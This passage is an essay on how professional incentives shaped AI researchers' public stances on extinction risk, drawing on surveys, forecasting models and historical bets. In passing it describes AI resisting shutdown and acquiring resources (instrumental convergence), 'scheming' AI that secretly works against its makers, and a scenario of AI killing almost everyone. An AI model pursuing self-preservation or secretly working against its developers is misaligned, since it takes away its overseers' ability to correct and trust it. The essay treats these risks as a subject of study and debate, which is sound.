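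Krueger has a stake in this history. He is now an assistant professor at Montreal, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also lists him as chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. Politicians, at least, no longer treat the subject as taboo. The record on openparliament.ca lists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has warned about advanced AI since the mid-2010s, among the committee's other witnesses that hour.

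### How researchers treated the first people to worry

Krueger recalls more ridicule than retaliation. When another student asked over drinks what would happen once people built superhuman AI, Krueger said it would probably eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. After Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, played down such fears on Radio-Canada and sent the interview to his research group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The argument ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

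Krueger's testimony is good evidence of ridicule and fear but weak evidence of damaged careers. He was evidently willing to contradict his supervisor in front of the whole group, and he still became a professor. He doesn't name anyone who lost a job or a grant for talking about extinction. Anyone who did may have left the field, but researchers can also fear a penalty that nobody imposes.

Seniority gave only partial protection. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who coauthored the standard AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. Krueger expected this to end the claim that no serious researcher was worried, but he recalls that the deep-learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods used before machine learning took over. Russell kept his chair and founded a research center on AI safety at Berkeley in 2016,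 so he lost little by the usual measures. But he seems to have had less authority among the researchers then on the rise. Yampolskiy similarly dismisses many skeptics as experts in the wrong branch of AI.

The best-known put-down came from Andrew Ng in 2015, nine years before his letter on the psychology of AI doom. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that superhuman machines were too far off for anyone to do useful work on the problem, not that they were impossible. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His reply works only if somebody is already trying to build such machines, and in 2015 researchers could reasonably disagree about that. Ng's argument has weakened since then,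 because several companies now say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence.

Ng's remark doesn't show that dismissing the danger raised anyone's standing. He was already famous for his research and online courses, and nobody can tell whether the joke added to that. It may have done more to lower the standing of others, since a student who wanted to work on the problem now had to explain to colleagues why it wasn't like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

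By about 2016, open mockery had mostly given way to politeness. Krueger would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how AI models work internally, describes the same reaction from the listener's point of view. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, she compares it to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

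### Why the field was slow to worry

In *Facing ai extinction*, Krueger attributes researchers' skepticism mainly to the field's culture and history. AI researchers had promised human-level machines before and failed to deliver. By 2012, most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower goals such as self-driving cars. Anyone who talked about superintelligence sounded like the people who had embarrassed the field, so modest predictions were good for a researcher's reputation.

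The warnings also came largely from outsiders, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Krueger says researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. A researcher risks no standing among colleagues by agreeing that a philosopher doesn't understand neural networks. Still, the reaction to Russell suggests that a warning from inside the field would not have been enough.

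Deep learning was also enjoying its first great success. In the summer of 2009, a professor gave Krueger and other students a five-minute introduction to it, ending with the conventional wisdom that it didn't work. Three years later, a deep-learning system called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Reporters then sought out Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had kept working on neural networks when few others would, and all three played down the danger. Krueger thinks that considering whether success might be bad news would have spoiled the celebration. This is plausible, but Hinton and Bengio changed their minds later, when the field was far richer and more successful, so success alone can't have stopped them from worrying.

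Reviewers at machine-learning conferences prefer results they can measure. Nobody can run a safe experiment to find out whether an AI system would kill everyone, so the question doesn't lead to the kind of paper that builds a career. Some safety researchers reported in 2022 that their colleagues respected work on reliability but derided talk of superintelligence as unserious. The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" got a better reception, probably because it recast a vague fear as accidents that researchers could study.

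But this preference for measurable results did not favor skeptics. A paper arguing that extinction is unlikely would have had just as much trouble with reviewers, because no experiment can show that either. This may help explain why Swoboda and colleagues found the skeptics' case so little developed in scholarly journals. Joking about the risk might please senior colleagues, but it wouldn't get anyone tenure. The researchers who did best ignored the subject and made computers better at recognizing images or translating text.

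### What researchers think their colleagues believe

If the taboo had led researchers to misjudge one another's opinions, a survey could detect it by asking them what they believed and what they thought others believed. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, which covers natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met the eligibility requirement of having coauthored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Those 327 were about 5% of all eligible researchers.

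Four of the statements concerned catastrophe or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The researchers deliberately left "AGI" undefined.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
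| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

Respondents' average guess about their colleagues' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right, so these results don't show pluralistic ignorance on that question. But they underestimated by 16 percentage points how many colleagues expected revolutionary change. The method can also detect larger mistakes. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%.

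An average can be accurate even when many of the individual guesses are not. Respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 0–20%, and the researchers counted each choice as the middle of its range. If half had chosen 0–20% and half 60–80%, the average would have been 40%, close to the true 36%, although everyone would have been wrong by at least 26 points. Michael and colleagues report that individual guesses across the whole survey were off by about 20 points on average, and that the respondents who felt completely confident did worst. Many researchers probably misjudged their colleagues' views on catastrophe, but about as much in one direction as in the other.

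The survey also took place about a decade after Krueger entered the field, so it can't show what researchers believed about each other when he was a student. Respondents estimated what their colleagues thought, but didn't report which views were safe to express. A young researcher could know that a third of the field considered a catastrophe plausible and still expect a hiring committee drawn from the other two-thirds. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important because they expect reviewers to reject it.

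The 36% figure is rough. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the field's main professional association, and many respondents heard about the survey on Twitter. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than others to agree that such a catastrophe was plausible. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something milder than nuclear war. A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the organizers, pointed out that "plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and "not impossible" to another.

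### Unfamiliar ideas and low concern

Krueger says AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for extinction risk. Severin Field tested a similar claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

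But 43% of the same group agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. This figure and the previous one add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, just as an engineer can think that bridge builders should worry about collapses and also that newspapers exaggerate the danger.

Respondents who knew less about safety research were less worried. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, or had only heard the name. People less familiar with the term were more likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers.

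Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the literature rather than from rejecting it. The reverse is also possible, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship program that funded the survey. They knew the terms and rarely thought the risks overstated, so they could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern.

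Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The readings had no statistically significant effect on opinions. This is only weak evidence that ignorance of the arguments isn't the main reason for skepticism, because only 87 people got past this stage and people learn little about a field from a few minutes of reading.

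### Why "most worried" does not mean "most likely"

The survey that skeptics are most likely to cite comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from people who had published AI papers, and they believe it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They collected the responses in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, while 5.1% named hype and 3.4% named existential risk.

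Some related answers went into other categories. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, accounted for 4.0% of answers, and smaller numbers concerned superintelligence, unspecified safety problems or human disempowerment. Together with the 3.4%, these make up at most 12% of answers, since a single answer could count in up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result a corrective to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* but grants that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

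The question records only each researcher's top concern, so it can't show how likely researchers think extinction is. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried more about job losses, which they considered nearly certain, 0% would name existential risk. If 100 others put the chance at one in a thousand but worried about extinction more than anything else because it would be so terrible, 100% would name it. The survey would make the second group look far more alarmed than the first, even though it is far more skeptical that extinction will happen.

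O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open-ended question because they distrust surveys that ask for probabilities. They criticize a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, run by an organization that focuses on existential risk, for treating its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future. They are right that building AI systems doesn't make someone a good forecaster. But counting skeptics requires asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is.

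In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites found at least as much concern. By then, a researcher who dismissed the danger entirely disagreed with a large part of the profession.

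Newer evidence, besides the 2026 survey about slowing AI development, includes the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth round of a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at prediction. Members estimate the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Because the same people answer repeatedly over time, the panel could eventually show whether individuals change their views after changing jobs, which a single survey can't.

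### After Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. *The Problem*, an essay about the dangers of superintelligence, calls them the three most cited living scientists in the field. After the statement, it was no longer plausible to claim that only outsiders and followers of old-fashioned AI were worried.

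Bengio changed his view gradually, and well before 2023 he had moved from blaming science fiction to calling the danger a valid concern for a few specialists. Hinton was in his seventies and no longer needed anyone's approval to get a job. Their examples don't show that a junior researcher could have spoken up safely, but they probably made speaking up safer for later researchers. Hinton's warnings did not stop him from winning a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his early work on neural networks.

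Even Hinton seems to adjust his numbers to his audience. *The Problem* quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. In a question-and-answer session in April 2024, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. The second figure had no time limit, which could explain part of the gap. He may also have chosen the lower figure to give weight to less worried colleagues, which is reasonable, or so that officials would take it seriously.

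Less famous researchers also changed their minds. In 2019, when OpenAI was nervous about releasing its language model GPT-2, Nicholas Carlini attended a discussion as Google's representative to argue that this caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Carlini writes in *machines of ruthless efficiency* that he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model wasn't capable enough to hurt anyone and the people worried about future models had a point. A skeptic can earn a reputation for good judgment by making a correct prediction about one system, even when that prediction is little evidence about the next system.

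Concern about AI can now lead to a career. Krueger told Transformer that most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". Applications to one well-known training program for safety researchers rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is almost as low as Harvard's. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses.

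AI companies now do much of the safety research themselves, and they pay well. The average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But OpenAI's engineers get those salaries whether or not they fear extinction, so the gap doesn't show that people earn more for being alarmed. A company can also hire someone who dismisses warnings of catastrophe to make its models more reliable. A nonprofit whose donors fear a catastrophe is more likely to care what its staff believe.

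Researchers inside AI companies still face some pressure not to publish unfavorable findings. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, which affected the projects people were willing to start. These accounts come from two people, at least one of whom feared retaliation, but they suggest that an employee can have a well-paid safety job and still find it hard to publish bad news.

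If company pay strongly affected beliefs, people in industry should answer surveys differently from academics. Karanam found that about the same share of each group named existential risk as their main worry, but industry respondents were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. In Field's survey, industry professionals were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but only about 18 of them took part. The differences are small, and people who were already relaxed about AI may have been more willing to take industry jobs.

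In 2014, LeCun's lack of concern about an AI catastrophe was the ordinary view among leading deep-learning researchers. He became a dissenter because Hinton and Bengio grew concerned while his view stayed the same. Field quotes his estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe as effectively zero, compared with Yampolskiy's 99%. LeCun's scientific standing rests on decades of work on neural networks that recognize images, and his dissent seems to have done it little harm. The interviews he now gives about extinction make him more visible, but there is no sign that they have increased colleagues' respect for his research.

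An established skeptic's professional security doesn't protect a doctoral student who agrees with him. In a department where the professors have signed statements about extinction and most new funding is for safety research, a student who thinks the danger is imaginary may be the one who hesitates before replying to the mailing list.

### The skeptics' reply

Skeptics can answer that rewards and taboos are not needed to explain their views. People who build AI systems see them fail every day, which may make them doubt that such systems could take over the world. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the field's main professional association, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who believes that has little reason to fear that those approaches will cause extinction, whatever their colleagues think.

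The London survey gives this reply some support, since researchers' worries fit their technical opinions. Among those who didn't think AGI was inevitable, about 10% named hype as their main worry and 1% named existential risk or alignment. Among those who did, 2% named hype and 5% named existential risk or alignment. Field also found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, which is the reverse of Krueger's complaint about ignorance.

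But people who know a lot about present systems may not know what future ones will do. The conventional wisdom that Krueger heard in 2009 also came from experts, and AlexNet overturned it within three years. AI has improved greatly since most of these surveys, so opinions based on the failures of older models need checking against newer ones. Expertise explains why somebody was a skeptic in 2015 better than it justifies trusting the same opinion today.

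Skeptics also complain that safety researchers have formed a closed circle of their own. Transformer describes a small community in London and the San Francisco Bay Area whose members often fund, hire, live with and date one another. Many publish on their own websites instead of submitting papers for peer review. One forum admits only people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A member of such a group who decided that extinction was very unlikely could lose friends, a grant and a place to live.

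Some of the critics take the danger seriously. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI (AI that secretly works against its makers) to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. They warn of "groupthink" among a small set of overlapping authors. Krueger has complained that safety researchers outside universities avoid mainstream venues and make excuses such as not knowing how to write machine-learning papers. His criticism carries more weight than a skeptic's would because he wants the field to succeed.

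A close community would also be likely to form if most academics refused to discuss a subject for ten years, because the people who cared about it would have to find money, jobs and readers elsewhere. University departments may therefore have rewarded people for ignoring the risk of extinction while safety groups rewarded people for fearing it.

### How to measure the effect of a public stance

No study has measured how a public stance on AI catastrophe affects a researcher's chances of being hired, cited or funded. The evidence consists of opinion surveys and people's recollections of how others treated them.

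Researchers could isolate the effect in an experiment by sending professors the same postdoctoral application in three versions that differ only in a link to a short essay by the applicant. The applicant would call extinction from AI a serious danger in one essay, call it a fantasy in another, and write about something else in the third. The professors would agree in advance to rate invented applications without knowing what the study was about, and would say whether they would interview each applicant.

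Such a study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between interview rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, by the usual statistical standard, each version needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

ratings. For rates of 30% and 40%, that is about 350 ratings per version, or more than 1,000 in all. The number of professors could be smaller if each rated several applications. Sending some of the applications to AI companies and safety nonprofits would show whether they reward different opinions.

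The experiment would miss slower effects, such as citations and invitations, so researchers would also need career records. They could compare people who took a side in public with similar people who said nothing, before and after the statement. Suppose that skeptics' citations rose from 40 to 70 a year, while those of silent researchers with similar records rose from 40 to 60. The gain associated with skepticism would be

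(70 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 10 citations a year.

If the citations of researchers who warned of extinction rose from 40 to 75, their gain relative to researchers who stayed silent would be 15. Both warning and skepticism would then have raised citations more than silence, with warning raising them the most. Anyone making this comparison would have to check that the groups had similar citation trends beforehand, because people often speak out when they are already becoming well known. They would also need separate results for the years before and after 2023, since a single average could hide a penalty for alarm that later became a reward.

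## Who pays for being wrong

A warning about a rare disaster can be sound and still look foolish for decades. Suppose that a catastrophe really does have a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of 20 quiet years in a row is

0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82,

so a skeptic who says it won't happen will probably look right for the whole period. The chance of a quiet 40-year career is still 67%. It takes about 69 years for such a disaster to become more likely than not, and by then most of the people who argued about it have retired or died.

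Years without a catastrophe are usually only weak evidence for the skeptic. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, 20 quiet years should raise the odds that the second is right by a factor of only 1.22. They would be much stronger evidence against an estimate of 10% a year, which would give 20 quiet years only a 12% chance. Few people make this calculation, and they notice instead that somebody predicted a disaster and it hasn't happened.

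An ordinary disaster embarrasses the people who dismissed it, as John Ioannidis found when American deaths from COVID-19 passed a million. After human extinction, nobody would be left to criticize the skeptics or congratulate the people who warned of it.

### When prevention works

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks exaggerated. Suppose precautions stop a real hazard 90% of the time. The public will see no disaster 90% of the time if the hazard was real and 100% of the time if it was imaginary, so the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that the hazard was imaginary.

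The argument over the Y2K bug is about this problem. Pinker, who considers it a false alarm, was right to look at places that had barely prepared, because they show what happened without much prevention. But many of those places depended less on computers, or used software that American and European suppliers had already repaired. Some errors still got through, including a date error in Sheffield, England, that led a hospital laboratory to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The bug was real, and the remaining dispute is whether it justified such expensive repairs or whether many organizations could have fixed their systems as they failed.

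People can more easily give credit for a warning when instruments record the damage. Sabin (2013) says in *Betting the Future of the Planet* that nations would never have passed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, if scientists hadn't raised the alarm. Researchers had measured ozone loss over Antarctica before the treaty, and three chemists who had explained how ozone breaks down won a Nobel Prize in 1995. If a catastrophe comes without smaller losses beforehand, the people who forecast it have no such record to point to.

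### A contest between forecasters

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models how rewards affect people who forecast economic growth. Some clients follow forecasters' accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. The forecasters all have the same information and agree on the odds, but they publish different predictions because a forecaster who is right alone gets more new clients than one who is right along with everybody else. The share of forecasters predicting each outcome ends up matching that outcome's true probability.

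In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) calculate the payoff in such a contest as the chance that a forecast is right, divided by the number of rivals who will have made the same correct forecast. The same rule can apply to a yes-or-no prediction about a catastrophe.

Suppose that *N* experts all put the probability of a catastrophe at *q*. Each must publicly predict either catastrophe or safety, and those who turn out to be right share a prize worth *V*. If the catastrophe happens, they can enjoy only a fraction *s* of the prize. Let *x* be the share of experts who predict catastrophe. Each of them can expect

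*qsV* / (*xN*),

and each expert who predicts safety can expect

(1 − *q*)*V* / ((1 − *x*)*N*).

If one prediction pays better, experts will switch to it and divide its prize among more people, until the two pay the same. Setting the two expressions equal gives

*x* = *qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*).

With *q* = 10% and *s* = 1, the share predicting catastrophe is 10%, the same as its true probability. If the catastrophe would destroy half the value of the prize, *s* is 0.5 and the share falls to about 5%. If it would kill everyone, *s* is zero and nobody predicts it.

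At 10%, an honest expert who had to choose one answer would also predict safety. The distortion is clearer at *q* = 60%, where every honest expert would predict catastrophe, but every expert in the contest would still predict safety if nobody could enjoy the prize after a catastrophe.

**Attention paid at once.** Experts don't have to wait for the outcome to get interviews and donations. Suppose that those who predict catastrophe also share immediate rewards worth *aV*, and those who predict safety share immediate rewards worth *bV*. The formula becomes

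*x* = (*qs* + *a*) / (*qs* + *a* + 1 − *q* + *b*).

| Value left after a catastrophe (*s*) | Immediate reward for alarm (*a*) | Immediate reward for skepticism (*b*) | Share predicting catastrophe when *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% |

A fairly small immediate reward brings the share predicting extinction back to 10%, and a larger one raises it well above the true odds. When each side receives the same total immediate reward, members of the smaller side get more each because fewer people share it. If those rewards are very large compared with the prize for being right, about half of the experts will predict catastrophe whatever the real danger is. This would look much like false balance, except that the even split would come from the experts' own choices rather than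 an editor's.

The model assumes that experts care only about rewards, agree about the danger and can't simply say "10%". None of these assumptions is quite true, but the model does show that the timing of rewards matters a great deal. Extinction favors the skeptics if experts are rewarded only for being right, but it may not if they are rewarded when they speak.

Some experts also care more about looking competent than about winning. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the audience takes forecasts at face value, such an expert should forecast closer to what everyone already expects than an honest forecaster would. Suppose everyone expects 2% growth and a forecaster's own research, which is equally reliable, points to 6%. The honest forecast is 4%. A forecaster protecting a reputation would say 3%, and one competing for a prize would say about 4.5%. If the audience recognizes the caution,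 the forecasts become vaguer instead of biased. This caution could help explain why junior AI researchers on either side of the debate keep quiet.

The data suggest that economic forecasters mostly behave as if they were in a contest. In the working paper behind the 1999 article, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1997) examined 20 years of growth forecasts and found that the consensus beat almost every individual forecaster. Many forecasters still departed from it substantially and regularly, and those whose pay depended most on publicity departed furthest. But economists find out within a year or so whether a growth forecast was right. Forecasts about extinction lack such quick feedback, so competition over accuracy should be weaker and immediate attention should matter more.

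### The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, became famous by predicting that population growth would cause mass famine. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* sold more than two million copies, and he appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026). The economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would make resources more plentiful, watched one of those appearances at home. "It absolutely drove me out of my skull," he later said in an interview quoted by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2016). Ehrlich was reaching a vast audience, while Simon felt he could only "go talk to five people".

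In 1980 Simon published an attack in *Science* on the predictions of scarcity, and he and Ehrlich soon agreed on a bet. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose a $1,000 basket of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket's price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, and they would pay him if it was lower. Simon took the larger risk, since a price can rise without limit but can't fall below zero.

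The metals lost almost 58% of their value, and Simon received a check for $576.07. He was lucky, because metal prices had mostly risen during the 1970s, which made 1980 a good year to bet on a fall. Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, a review of Sabin's book about the bet, reports that Ehrlich would have won the bet in 63% of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. It attributes this mostly to a collapse in commodity prices after the First World War.

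Metal prices were also a poor measure of what worried Ehrlich, since a forest can disappear while copper gets cheaper. Legal Planet's writer, a friend of Ehrlich's for 30 years, argues that Ehrlich won in many respects. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 environmental trends, including global temperature. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare rather than the state of the atmosphere. Even after a bet is settled, the two sides may never agree on whether it measured the right thing.

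Losing the bet did Ehrlich very little harm. In 1990, the year he lost, he received a MacArthur Fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields that have no Nobel Prize. Several more awards followed, and his prize money in the 1990s came to over a million dollars, some of it shared with his wife and coauthor, Anne. Ehrlich attributed the honors to having lived a long time, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026).

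Of these honors, at least the Crafoord Prize was for research, on how animal populations survive in fragmented habitats, rather than for predicting disaster. Ehrlich had also coauthored an important 1964 paper on how plants and butterflies evolve together. The judges in 1990 may also have chosen him before the bet ended. But his forecast of huge famines in the 1970s had already failed by then, and it hadn't ruined his standing as a scientist. He had some harsh critics all his life. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) says he seemingly embraced every prediction of doom he met.

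**What winning brought Simon**

Simon complained that the doomsayers had been wrong for 25 years and yet "their credibility and influence waxes even greater". According to Sabin's book, his academic salary was below average and fell after inflation between 1988 and 1997. The Independent Institute reports that the University of Maryland's economics department twice rejected him, so the university put him in its business college.

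His complaint is fair but incomplete. Simon published in several of the leading economics journals, and a long article in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1990 made him the hero of the bet. He also became a hero to conservatives, and the think tank that honored Bjørn Lomborg has given an annual award in Simon's name since 2001. Ehrlich had been famous for more than 20 years before the bet ended, so comparing their fame afterwards doesn't show how much winning or losing mattered, though it does show that one public victory didn't reverse their public standing.

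The failed forecasts harmed people who had not made them. Sabin says they damaged the credibility of scientists who later called for action on climate change, and he quotes the judge Richard Posner's complaint that Ehrlich was "repeatedly crying wolf". Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* says the Ehrlichs' work encouraged China's one-child policy and mass sterilization programs in India, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret.

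Sabin thinks Simon's optimism also did harm, by making environmental problems harder to solve. Simon liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner, but didn't acknowledge that environmentalists' warnings had helped bring about the regulations that cleaned them. Sabin also thinks that eager audiences encouraged both men to make dramatic claims, which fits the immediate rewards in the contest model.

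### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and suggested that bets should be on verifiable predictions, not on which speaker an audience prefers.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered with a list of Pinker's predictions. By Alexander's account, Pinker had doubted since 2019, when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, that AI would get much smarter. In 2022 Alexander expected larger models to stop failing at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I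 doubt it will improve exponentially." GPT-4 could count the trophies, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Although Alexander chose the quotations, they are good evidence that Pinker underestimated the pace of progress. They are weaker evidence that he is wrong about extinction, because he also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow into omniscience, and that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. An AI could solve the Navier–Stokes problem and still need years of laboratory work to make a weapon. Pinker's mistakes do remove one reason for calm, the belief that machines would stay too limited to be dangerous.

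In November Pinker replied with a very long essay. Alexander had coauthored "AI 2027", and Pinker pointed out that 2027 was only about six weeks away. It is fair to press forecasters on the dates they name, but it was too early to call this forecast wrong, because the scenario has AI transforming research during 2027 and killing almost everyone in mid-2030.

There is little sign that either Pinker or Alexander lost standing. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, interviewed Pinker four days after the reply and introduced him with his Harvard chair, prizes and books. Pinker had called Alexander's brilliance "enviable" while declining to debate him. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire, awarded points to both. However, a few weeks is little time for a reputation to suffer, and both men have readers who came to them for other subjects.

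### "AI 2027" and the setback of late 2025

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published their scenario, *AI 2027*, on April 3, 2025. They wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and included many figures that anyone could check later. Their mode, or single most likely year for human-level AI, was 2027, and their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode, but by the forecaster's own estimate there is an 80% chance that human-level AI won't arrive that year. The distinction between mode and median is correct, but it also gives the forecasters an excuse if 2027 passes without human-level AI, and most readers will remember the year in the title.

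The scenario's timeline soon looked too fast. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after much hype, and it disappointed many users. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". By December, critics and ordinary users commonly believed that progress had stalled or that AI was useless, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025).

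One disappointing product couldn't prove that much. Most of the 20 safety advocates and researchers interviewed for the Obsolete article had lengthened their timelines only slightly, and Stuart Russell said the case for worry "isn't about imminence". He is right that AI could be dangerous whether it arrives in 2027 or 2045. But a warning that doesn't depend on a date can't lose credibility when a predicted date passes, so it shouldn't gain much when AI progress suddenly speeds up.

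In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify, and later raised that figure to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their prediction of $18 billion.

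Their own forecasts moved in both directions. After the disappointments of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive forecast had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

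In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. METR's estimate concerns AI research, and an AI that is excellent at improving AI might still lack the data to outperform experts in other fields. This is a serious objection to inferring superintelligence from automated research, but it doesn't support the claim that progress had stalled.

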